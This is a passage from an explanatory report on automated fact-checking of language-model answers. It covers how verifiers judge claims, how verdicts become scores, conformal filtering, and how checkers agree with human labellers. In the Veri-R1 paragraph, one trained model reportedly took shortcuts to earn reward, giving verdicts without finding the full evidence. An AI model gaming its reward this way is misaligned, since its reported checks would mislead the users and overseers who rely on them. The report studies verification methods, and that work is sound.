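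The system flags the whole text if even one claim is contradicted. On news summaries, with the language model Gemma 2 extracting the claims, it caught 96% of the unfaithful summaries, but about a third of the summaries it flagged were faithful.

A prompted language model reads the claim and the evidence together, along with instructions that define the labels. It can combine several passages and give reasons for its verdict. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares several verifiers on 208 items from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims:

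| Verifier | Supported claims it rejected | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a small entailment model | 75% | 3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 54% | 8% |
| AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model for checking citations | 10% | 47% |

DeBERTa accepted almost no false claims, but it rejected three quarters of the claims that the evidence supported. GPT-4o was less strict but still rejected over half of them. AttrScore rejected few supported claims but missed nearly half of the unsupported ones, and even these results are inflated because the researchers had chosen its prompt using the same 208 items. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its error rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

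*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to search for their own evidence. The models learned to plan a check, run up to three searches of a fixed collection, reason about each result, and give a verdict with a list of the evidence behind it. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on the verdict, the choice of evidence and the format of the answer. A correct verdict of "supported" or "refuted" earned the full reward for that part only if the model had found all the evidence that human annotators had marked. It earned half if the model had found more than half of that evidence, and nothing otherwise. Without this condition, one model began to take shortcuts, and the share of its answers backed by complete evidence fell sharply.

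On the FEVER dataset, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both the right label and the right evidence for 19% of claims before training and 49% after. GPT-4o, using the same search tool without special training, did so for 41%. GPT-4o was still better at the label alone, with 74% correct against 70%, so the trained model's advantage was in selecting evidence. He and colleagues had kept only claims that GPT-4o judged correctly when given the evidence directly, so its mistakes here probably came more from searching than from reading. The open web would be a harder test than their fixed collection.

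A panel of verifiers can discuss each claim before judging it. In *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025), three language-model agents with assigned roles, such as critic, scientist or news author, speak in turn over two rounds. Each can read the earlier arguments and search for more evidence. The agents then decide by majority vote whether the claim is true or false. Ning and colleagues compared the panel with SAFE and with FIRE, a checker that searches only when its model is unsure. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the panel had the best or joint-best F1 score in 8 of 10 comparisons. On one set of 184 claims, it caught 59% of the false ones, while SAFE and FIRE each caught 44%.

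With the stronger GPT-4o, the panel's results were mixed. One version did worse than the others because it ended the debate if all the agents agreed in the first round, which left no chance to correct their verdict if it was wrong.

### Contradicted, or just not found

Even with the right page in front of it, a verifier needs suitable labels. The correct verdict on the false Curie claim depends on which passage the search returns:

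| What the passage contains | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie's share of the 1911 chemistry prize was 1/1. | Contradicted |
| Marie Curie won the 1911 chemistry prize. | Not settled |
| Marie Curie and her husband shared the 1903 physics prize. | Not settled |
| Marie Curie's husband died in 1906. | Not settled, unless the verifier also knows that he could not have won after his death |

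If the only labels are "supported" and "not supported", all four passages lead to the same verdict, and the reader can't tell whether the checker found an error or merely failed to find evidence. Amatya and colleagues object that a true claim gets the same label as a false one when the search finds no support for it. BAFE has this problem because it counts every unsupported claim as an error. In Saeed and Razniewski's audit, unsettled claims far outnumbered contradicted ones, and combining the two would have made nearly a third of GPT-5-mini's claims look false.

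A claim that the evidence contradicts needs correcting, while one that the evidence doesn't settle needs another search or a person who knows the subject. *GroundedGEO* (2026), a study of how AI systems use evidence when ranking search results, similarly distinguishes claims that fail against adequate evidence from those that fail because the evidence was inadequate.

Verifiers are less accurate with the extra label. On the same 2,468 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 74% for their system with two labels and 57% with three. Part of the drop is expected, because random guessing scores 50% with two labels and 33% with three. A checker tested by Saeed and Razniewski also made mistakes about contradiction. They asked a person to correct 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 with each label. The person labeled only 24 claims as contradicted, so at least nine of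 the checker's 33 contradiction verdicts were wrong.

He and colleagues found that "refuted" was generally the hardest label to get right. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of more complicated claims than those in FEVER, their trained Qwen model gave the right label and evidence for 30% of supported claims but only 11% of refuted ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 33% and 4%. He and colleagues suggest that refuting a claim is harder because the verifier needs a passage that specifically conflicts with it, and any page about the right subject may look relevant. On FEVER, their trained model did equally well on both labels.

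The study also found that larger models were less likely to answer "not enough info". A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without the special training often labelled claims that lacked sufficient evidence as refuted, whereas the 3-billion-parameter version correctly labelled more of them. A checker's designers therefore can't assume that a more capable verifier will be better at recognising missing evidence. They can measure this by testing it on claims for which the collection has no evidence.

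### When the verifier answers from memory

A language model used as a verifier may judge a claim by whether it sounds right given what the model already knows, rather than by the retrieved evidence. The verdict might still be correct, but it would not be based on the passage shown beside it, so reading the passage would not tell a reader how the verifier decided. The verifier's own knowledge can also be out of date, and it may contain the same errors as the generator's.

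*GroundedGEO* reports that an AI judge with access to the evidence recognised most supported claims but also accepted many unsupported ones. This would be expected if the judge relied on plausibility, but the totals alone can't show that it did.

Some checkers rely on the model's memory to save money. FIRE searches only when its model is unsure, and one version of the MAD-Fact panel lets each agent decide whether to search. FastFact, which also relies heavily on its model's own knowledge, ran about 5 searches per answer in Wang and colleagues' tests, compared with 21 for their system. On the sentences that both covered, FastFact's balanced accuracy was 65% and their system's was 74%. The systems differ in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole gap. A more basic problem is that a model that searches only when unsure won't check false claims that it is confident are true.

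The method in *Cited but Unused* suggests testing a verifier by changing the key fact in a passage that settles a claim. For the Curie claim, the edited page would list Marie and Pierre Curie as joint winners of the 1911 chemistry prize. If the verifier is using the passage, it should now return "supported". If it still returns "contradicted", its verdict is historically correct but not based on the passage. Repeating this with a few hundred claims would give an estimate of how often the verifier relies on memory.

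A checker can also require the verifier to quote the words that justify its verdict, and use a program to confirm that the quotation appears in the source. *EvoTrustRAG* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to facts extracted from retrieved pages, discarding any that can't be matched to an exact quotation. This prevents invented evidence, but a verifier that has already reached a verdict can still choose a real quotation that doesn't justify it.

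### Sources that disagree or are out of date

Retrieved pages may also contradict each other. Ge and colleagues searched Google for 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already settled. For 611 of them, nearly one in five, GPT-4 found at least one page that supported the claim and one that refuted it. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit international football over remarks by President Macron. The search results for it included an article from the BBC and one from Mehr News Agency, which the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check considers untrustworthy.

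Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of the 611 claims. Ge and colleagues then tested several language models on these 287. One method had the model judge each passage separately and take a majority vote. It was right 83% of the time, but answering "false" every time would have scored 82%, because 236 of the claims were false. A majority vote works badly when misleading pages outnumber accurate ones, and it counts pages that copy each other as separate votes.

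Another method was to tell the model how Media Bias/Fact Check rated each passage's source. When Ge and colleagues did this, the accuracy of three models rose by 0.7 to 2.8 percentage points, or at most eight more correct verdicts out of 287. Removing pages from low-rated sources before the model saw them changed accuracy by less than one point, and ranking passages partly by their source's rating lowered it by 1 to 5 points. A reliable source may not have the relevant information, and a model may need to see a misleading page to recognise what is wrong with it.

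Four language-technology researchers also did poorly on a sample of 20 of these claims. They were right about 49% of the time without the ratings and 50% with them, and they often answered "unsure". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that passing conflicting evidence to a person won't always settle whether a claim is true.

A checker therefore needs a way to report a conflict. Wang and colleagues' verifier records conflicting evidence internally, but its final verdict is "not enough information". This avoids false certainty but hides from the reader that the checker found evidence on both sides. The score that Oukelmoun and colleagues use also hides conflict, because strong support in one chunk and equally strong contradiction in another cancel out to zero, as if the document didn't mention the claim. Showing both passages with their sources and marking the claim as disputed would be more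 useful.

Sometimes two sources disagree because the facts have changed. Nie and colleagues give the example of a medical guideline that recommended 50 mg of a drug in 2015 and 100 mg in 2026. Their system answers questions rather than checking claims. It treats the difference as an update only if the text shows the order of the two recommendations and a specific event that connects them, such as a revision of the guideline. It then keeps both figures and marks the earlier one as historical when the question is about the present. If the connection is missing, the system leaves the conflict unresolved, because the newer page could be wrong or someone could have planted it.

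The verdict therefore depends on the date the claim refers to. "The recommended dose was 50 mg in 2015" is true, but "The recommended dose is 50 mg" is false under the new guideline. If the splitter drops the date, the verifier can't determine which of these the answer meant. Ning and colleagues give an example in which an answer, citing the latest statistics, puts the population of China's Zhuang ethnic group at more than 18 million. They mark this as false because the correct figure is more than 19 million. The claim is literally true, since any number above 19 million is also above 18 million, and is false only as a report of the latest figure.

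The reference answers used to test a checker can go out of date as well. In the Mexican test set, one reference answer was an outdated tax amount, so all four models under test were marked wrong for giving the current one. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* reports that the audit caught the mistake because the stored copy of the law contained the current amount.

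## Turning verdicts into a score or a decision

Once every claim has a verdict, an overseer can combine the verdicts into a score for the answer or act on the claims that the checker rejected. The score can be accurate even if many verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out, but a decision about one sentence depends on the verdict for that sentence.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the checker supports. Factual precision is

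P = S / T

An answer can get a high precision by saying very little. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" scores 100%. To discourage this, researchers add a measure of recall, which compares the supported claims with a target number K:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The Curie answer has five supported claims out of six. With K set at 10, its precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.50 and its F1@K is 0.625. The one-sentence answer has an F1@K of only 0.18.

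F1@K penalises short answers but not padding. Adding two true but irrelevant claims to the Curie answer would raise its F1@K from 0.625 to 0.78, because padding raises recall as well as precision until the answer reaches K supported claims.

Even the formula for F1@K varies between papers. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates recall from all the claims in an answer, supported or not. By this definition, the Curie answer has a recall of 0.6 and an F1@K of 0.70, because the false claim about her husband counts towards the target.

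### Weighting facts by importance

This kind of recall measures how much information an answer contains, regardless of its importance. An answer that correctly listed ten of Curie's addresses and left out her Nobel Prizes would have perfect recall at K = 10. K is usually the median number of claims in the compared models' answers. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that the number of facts a good answer needs can't be inferred from the models' behaviour, because it depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants.

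They build a list of reference facts instead. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). The weight of a fact is

weight = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the reference facts.

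Suppose there are three reference facts about Curie, and α and β are both 1. Two of the facts, that she won two Nobel Prizes and that she discovered polonium and radium, get 5 on both ratings, so each has a weight of 2. The third, that she was born in Warsaw, gets 3 on both, so it has a weight of 1. The example answer covers the prizes and the birthplace but not the discoveries, so its unweighted recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and its weighted recall is 3/5, or 0.60.

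Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered a few very important facts better than the full set of relevant ones. The absolute scores are hard to interpret. On biographies, the best model had a recall of 10.9% and a precision of 14.1%, whereas human checkers in 2023 found 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims supported. The retrieved documents probably contained too little information, since they yielded about 11 reference facts per person. The paper also concludes that models have higher precision than recall, but on one of its three sets of questions, half the models had higher recall.

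### How much the score depends on conventions

Amatya and colleagues measured how far a score can move when the model stays the same and only the scoring changes:

| What changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| K goes from 5 to 29 | F1@K on the same biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Supported claims must also be relevant to the question | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions |
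| Answers with no claims are left out instead of scoring zero | One model's precision rises from 0.10 to 0.78 |
| Evidence comes from the person's Wikipedia article instead of a web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| A new version of the test questions replaces the old one | Scores shift by about 19 points |

Both values of K came from real models. K was 5 for a group of twelve models, five of which answered in a few words, and 29 when the researchers used a single model that wrote at length. Adding terse models to a comparison therefore lowers K and raises the scores of all the others. The model whose score jumped from 0.10 to 0.78 was one of the terse ones, and most of its answers contained no claims.

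The extracted claims also vary from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, the checker extracted an identical list of claims for fewer than half of them. In a separate test with SAFE, two evaluations of one model on 64 questions differed by 1.5 points, with a margin of error of up to 5 points. An improvement of two or three points between separate evaluations may therefore be noise. Scoring both models on the same questions in the same session removes some of that noise.

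The choice of evidence, K and relevance filter affected the scores more than any training method the study compared. A figure such as "85% factual" therefore means little without the evidence source, the splitter, K and the rule for empty answers.

### Longer answers are less accurate

Answer length also affects precision. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range.

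Although the drop looks small, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one if the number of claims rises in proportion to the number of words.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it could recall reliably. Precision fell further when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. Early mistakes had little effect on later accuracy. When the researchers put false details into the opening sentence of a biography and let GPT-4o continue, the rest was about as accurate as before, with a precision of 91.2% against 90.8%. Having more text to keep track of made no difference either.

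A model can therefore improve its precision just by writing less, and a fair comparison needs answers of similar length.

### How many flags are right

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, of which 4 are false. The checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Call each rejected claim a flag. On average, the checker raises

- 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 correct flags
- 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 false alarms

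If a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, an answer with 40 claims, four of them false, will get about seven flags on average, of which about 47% will be right. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance of catching all four errors is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If all 40 claims were true, the chance of getting no flags would be 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%.

The same checker can still produce a useful score. It accepts 33.2 of the 40 claims on average, giving a precision of 83% when the true figure is 90%. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct for this over many answers:

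true precision = (measured precision − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

Here 0.2 is the share of false claims that the checker accepts, and 0.9 is the share of true claims that it accepts. If the checker accepts 0.83 of all claims, the estimated share of claims that are true is 0.90. This kind of correction can't identify which of the seven flags are wrong.

Flags also become less reliable as generators improve. If one of the 40 claims is false, the checker raises on average 0.8 correct flags and 3.9 false alarms, so only 17% of its flags are right. To keep flags useful on accurate answers, the false-alarm rate has to fall along with the generator's error rate.

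These invented error rates are better than some real ones. Wang and colleagues' checker, running on GPT-5.1, also caught 80% of unsupported sentences, but it rejected 33% of supported ones. At those rates, the 40-claim answer would get about 15 flags, and only a fifth of them would be correct.

The 41% and 1.5% figures assume that the checker's mistakes on different claims are independent. Zhao and colleagues' results give this some support. In their checker's verdicts, an unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, and had no clear effect on later ones. But they compared each claim with the average for its own answer, so their calculation can't show whether some answers are harder to check than others. A checker that retrieved a page about the wrong person, for example, would make many mistakes at once. If mistakes cluster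 like this, the average number of flags stays the same, but the checker is more likely to catch all four errors and also more likely to pass a wholly true answer.

### Acting on a flag

The simplest response is to delete every flagged claim. In the 40-claim example, this leaves about 33 claims, of which 0.8 are false on average, so true precision rises from 90% to almost 98%. The reader also loses between three and four true claims without knowing it.

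Deleting claims works badly when they depend on each other. If the checker wrongly removes the claim that Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911, the answer still says she was the first person to win two but no longer mentions the second. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that deletion often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful. Using a language model to rewrite the remaining text so that it reads smoothly can introduce new fabricated claims.

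Hedging keeps the claim and adds a warning, such as "no source found for this". It suits claims that the evidence doesn't settle, because any that are true stay in the answer. But if an answer has seven warnings and more than half are on true statements, readers may start to ignore them.

A contradicted claim is a better candidate for revision because the evidence against it may also contain the correct fact. With the Nobel page as evidence, a model could change the last sentence about Curie to say that she won the second prize alone. But if the claim was wrongly flagged, revision may replace a true statement with a false one, so the checker should test the new sentence too.

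Blocking the whole answer makes sense when a false claim would do more harm than no answer, as in an answer about a drug dose. Blocking every answer with at least one flag would stop 98.5% of 40-claim answers whose claims are all true. Blocking only answers with six or more flags would stop 21% of these answers and 74% of 40-claim answers with four false claims.

The remaining option is to send the flagged claims, about seven of the 40, to a person who can overrule the false alarms. However, there is a 59% chance that the checker accepted at least one of the four errors. The checker could use its confidence to decide which claims to send, but this works only if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

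### Setting a threshold with labelled examples

Most verifiers can give a claim a score instead of a simple yes or no, so someone has to decide how high a score is high enough. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to choose this threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. The method is called conformal filtering. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set out the steps:

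1. Collect the generator's answers to n questions, split them into claims and label each claim true or false.
2. Have the verifier score every claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
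5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above the chosen threshold.

Suppose the verifier scores the false Curie claim at 0.60 and the true ones above 0.90. The threshold for that answer is then 0.60. With 99 labelled answers and an acceptable error rate of 10%, the method uses the 90th threshold in the sorted list.

This works because a new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows what it is. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. So there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

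The guarantee is that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims, which is much stricter than 90% of claims being true. Mohri and Hashimoto reported achieving guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

Higher targets remove more of the answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested the method on systems that search several times before answering, using the results of each search to write the next query. The tests covered two models and three sets of 60 questions. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, that rose to between 96% and 97%, but the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of answers had any claims left.

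An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. The most extreme case was GPT-4o-mini answering real search queries, where 96% of the filtered answers passed but 90% were empty. Only 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

Part of the loss probably comes from the small number of examples. Each test used 30 labelled answers, and with a 95% target, the formula picks the highest of the 30 thresholds, so a single false claim with a high score is enough to make the filter extremely strict. The scoring method was also crude. It measured how similar a claim was to a retrieved document, and the false claim about Curie's 1911 prize is very similar to a page about that prize.

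In each of Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims. Conformal filtering treats those labels as correct, so it can't protect against errors that the generator and the labeller share.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the labelled answers and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. Chen and colleagues broke this assumption in two ways.

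When the threshold was set using claims written by GPT-4 and then applied to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by discarding many more true claims.

The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as more of the true claims in the new answers were replaced with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. When the labelled examples contained too few false claims, the results stayed well below the target. This is a serious limit for oversight, because a developer may not know how often a new model will produce convincing falsehoods.

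Much smaller changes can also weaken the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same but changed model settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the numerical precision of the weights. Across eight small models, testing only under the original settings substantially overstated how reliable the method would be in use. A developer who updates a model or changes its settings therefore needs to set the threshold again with fresh labels.

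Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all answers, so good results on easy questions can hide failures on hard ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) points out that the guarantee may be weaker for some groups, and offers a version that applies to each group separately. A separate guarantee for hard questions requires enough labelled examples of them.

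Other researchers have tried to stop the filter from leaving claims without their context. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that maps which claims follow from which others, and keeps a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. The method assumes these connections are already known, but often they aren't. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* avoids deleting claims by applying the calibration to how the model samples its answers.

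### What a check costs

Zhao and colleagues found that checking an answer cost 2 cents and took 40 seconds with FActScore, compared with 7 cents and 7 minutes with BAFE and 49 cents and 29 minutes with SAFE. Checking a million answers would cost about $21,000 with FActScore, $67,000 with BAFE and $493,000 with SAFE. Repeated searches and calls to a language model take up most of the time. On another set of answers, Wang and colleagues counted an average of 94 searches and 125 model calls per answer for SAFE.

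Rajendhran and colleagues describe the same problem in VeriScore. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, runs 23 searches and makes 23 more calls to judge the results, or 60 operations in total.

VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore, searches for each sentence instead of each claim. It then gives the answer and all the search results to one model, which lists the claims and their verdicts in a single call. The model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained on VeriScore's output. Searching by sentence cut the cost of searches by 39%. The average time per answer fell from 104 seconds to 23, which is about 4.5 times faster, although the paper reports 6.6 times.

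This saving can make the evidence worse, because VeriFastScore has to search before pronouns are resolved. It would send Google the sentence "She shared the second with her husband" unchanged. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that vague sentences can bring back irrelevant or insufficient evidence.

How much accuracy this loses depends on the use. When VeriScore and VeriFastScore scored 12 models, their scores had a correlation of 0.94, so either would do for ranking models. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.80. For individual claims, VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, which also makes mistakes, so some of the disagreements may be improvements. Even so, VeriFastScore is a much safer replacement for scoring models than for deciding which sentences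 to delete.

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the FastFact checker, which saves time by extracting claims from larger chunks of text and skipping the search when the model is already confident.

Using a smaller verifier also reduces computation. Chen and colleagues compared DeBERTa, a 184-million-parameter entailment model, with the 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b as scorers for conformal filtering. Filtering with DeBERTa left about as many answers non-empty and preserved about as much useful information. They report that DeBERTa needed less than a hundredth of the computation, but their own estimates for the two models imply about a thirtieth. DeBERTa rejected three quarters of the supported claims in the SciFact test, but this strictness matters less here because the labelled examples set the threshold, so the model only has to score true claims higher than false ones.

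## Agreement with human fact-checkers

To correct a checker's score or plan for its false alarms, you need to know how often it is wrong. Usually, people label a sample of the same claims and count how often the checker gives the same verdict. This percentage depends on which claims are in the sample and who labelled them, so it can be high for a useless checker or low for a good one.

### Correcting for chance

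Suppose people label 100 claims and find that 90 are true. A checker that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches no errors. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two labellers would reach if each kept their own overall shares of "true" and "false" but assigned the labels to claims at random. For the checker that accepts everything, chance agreement is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

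The checker in the earlier 40-claim example caught 80% of false claims and wrongly rejected 10% of true ones. On these 100 claims, it would give these verdicts:

| | People say true | People say false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Checker rejects | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

This checker agrees with people on 89 of the 100 claims, one fewer than the checker that accepts everything. By chance, both verdicts would be "true" on 0.90 × 0.83 = 74.7% of claims and "false" on 0.10 × 0.17 = 1.7%, so the expected agreement is 76.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53.

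Kappa also depends on the share of claims that are false. If half the claims were false, the same checker would agree with people on only 85% of them, but its kappa would rise to 0.70. So kappas from two studies are hard to compare unless their samples contained similar shares of false claims.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of labels, and it can look almost perfect when a study leaves out mixed verdicts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied replies from Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to users who had asked whether a post was true. Two people and a Claude model read 100 replies and decided whether each one called the post true, called it false, gave a mixed verdict or declined to answer. The two people agreed on 84% of the replies (kappa 0.76), and Claude agreed with each of them on 74% (kappa about 0.60). Among replies that both members of a pair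 had marked true or false, the people agreed on 99% (kappa 0.97) and Claude agreed with them on 96% to 97% (kappa 0.91 to 0.94). Nearly all the disagreements were about which replies counted as mixed.

### Three checkers against three students

Zhao and colleagues compared BAFE, FActScore and SAFE on 786 claims from 18 biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Three university students labelled every claim as supported or unsupported, and could search the whole internet to do so. They had first completed 40 minutes of training and 50 practice claims that the researchers reviewed. All three students gave the same label to 685 claims, or 87%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more labellers, was 0.77.

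FActScore agreed with the students' majority vote on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84% and BAFE on 89%. FActScore's figure is low partly because it relies on a single Wikipedia page, while the students could accept support from anywhere online.

These figures are raw agreement rates, so their meaning depends on how many of the claims were true. If the students had accepted 85% of them, a checker that accepted every claim would have agreed with the students more often than SAFE did. In this test, which BAFE's developers ran, BAFE agreed with the students on 38 more claims than SAFE did.

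### An audit of acceptances and rejections

Amatya and colleagues reported agreement with VeriScore separately for claims it accepted and claims it rejected. A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a checker's mistakes are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims, drawn from biographies and general answers written by six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims and took at most one claim from each answer.

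For each claim, the annotators saw the question, the original sentence and up to ten web search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They could not use their own knowledge or search further. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. The splitter sometimes extracted fragments such as a bare song title, which VeriScore then marked as supported.

| Comparison | Claims | Agreement | Kappa |
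|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore and first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison. In them, VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The last row covers only the claims on which the annotators agreed, which are likely to be the clearer ones, so 84% and 78% do not show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person.

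On the consensus claims, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The published percentages imply that it was wrong on three or four of roughly 120 acceptances and nearly 30 of roughly 80 rejections.

An overseer can therefore mostly trust VeriScore's acceptances but should recheck its rejections, because the search results support about a third of the rejected claims. These mistaken rejections also make VeriScore's scores too low. It accepted about 43% of the claims in biographies by the original Llama model. If the audit's percentages held for all of those claims, the search results would support about 62%.

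The 97% measures agreement on whether the search results supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The annotators could use only the search results they were given, so if those results repeated a common mistake, both the annotators and VeriScore would accept it. The students in the BAFE comparison could look for better sources, so that comparison also tested searching.

The asymmetry may not hold in other settings. When the same verifier checked biography claims against Wikipedia passages, the annotators confirmed 76% of its acceptances and 78% of its rejections, so its acceptances were no longer especially trustworthy. The share of rejections that are right would also fall if the generator were more accurate, as in the 40-claim example.

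The annotators also audited the relevance filter. They agreed with its decisions on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant, but only 55% of those it removed. The drop in precision that Amatya and colleagues measured after filtering is therefore an upper limit.

### Who the humans are

"Human agreement" can mean agreement with very different kinds of people. Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, but the online raters Jain and colleagues recruited were less accurate than an AI rater. A paper's authors know the labelling rules best, but they have an interest in the result, which is a good reason to hide the checker's verdicts from them. Specialists know the subject, but those who checked research reports for Huang and colleagues were wrong on about four claims in ten. Professional fact-checkers are experienced at finding sources, but they mostly work on disputed public statements, which differ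 from the sentences in a typical AI answer.

Studies often use students as the human fact-checkers. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from the FActScore dataset to test whether GPT-5-nano could judge factuality. The students gave the same label to 73.0% of the claims, while the model's labels matched one student's on 76.5% and the other's on 77.0%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model performs on par with individual annotators.

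This is a weak standard. If a claim is either true or false, one of the students must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. Even a perfect judge could not have averaged more than 86.5% agreement with them.

If the students were equally accurate and all errors, including the model's, were independent, the figures imply that each student was right about 84% of the time and the model about 89%. But people and models often have trouble with the same vague claims, and when they do, agreement overstates accuracy.

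Labellers disagree much less when they are given the correct answer. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) describes a test in which two people and a Gemini model compared 400 short answers with reference answers. Every pair had an overall kappa of at least 0.93. Agreement was lowest on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, where the two people had a kappa of 0.85. Doing well on this task shows that a grader can match answers, but a claim checker also has to find the evidence and decide what it supports.

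### Professional verdicts

Users of X can ask Grok or Perplexity's bot to fact-check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared the bots with human fact-checkers in *@Grok Is This True?*. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, instead of through the bot on X, agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at rates not significantly below 64.0%.

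Wack and Warren cite a larger sample from the same research, in which three hired professionals rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap is much smaller in this sample, although the version of Grok may also differ.

The professionals judged whole posts, which can mix several claims with opinion, and their ratings allowed for answers between true and false, whereas the students in the BAFE comparison judged single facts about people's lives with only two labels. Agreement of around 60% therefore doesn't mean that the professionals were careless.

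PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, offers a much larger set of professional verdicts. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, all now old, on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each rating and averaged the six scores.

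Standard models without search scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source.

The gains for the GPT models are hard to interpret, because 44% to 46% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. A model that finds this article can copy the verdict. No such article exists for most sentences in AI answers, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models would check them. A better test would block the fact-checkers' pages, or use claims that no fact-checker had yet published on.

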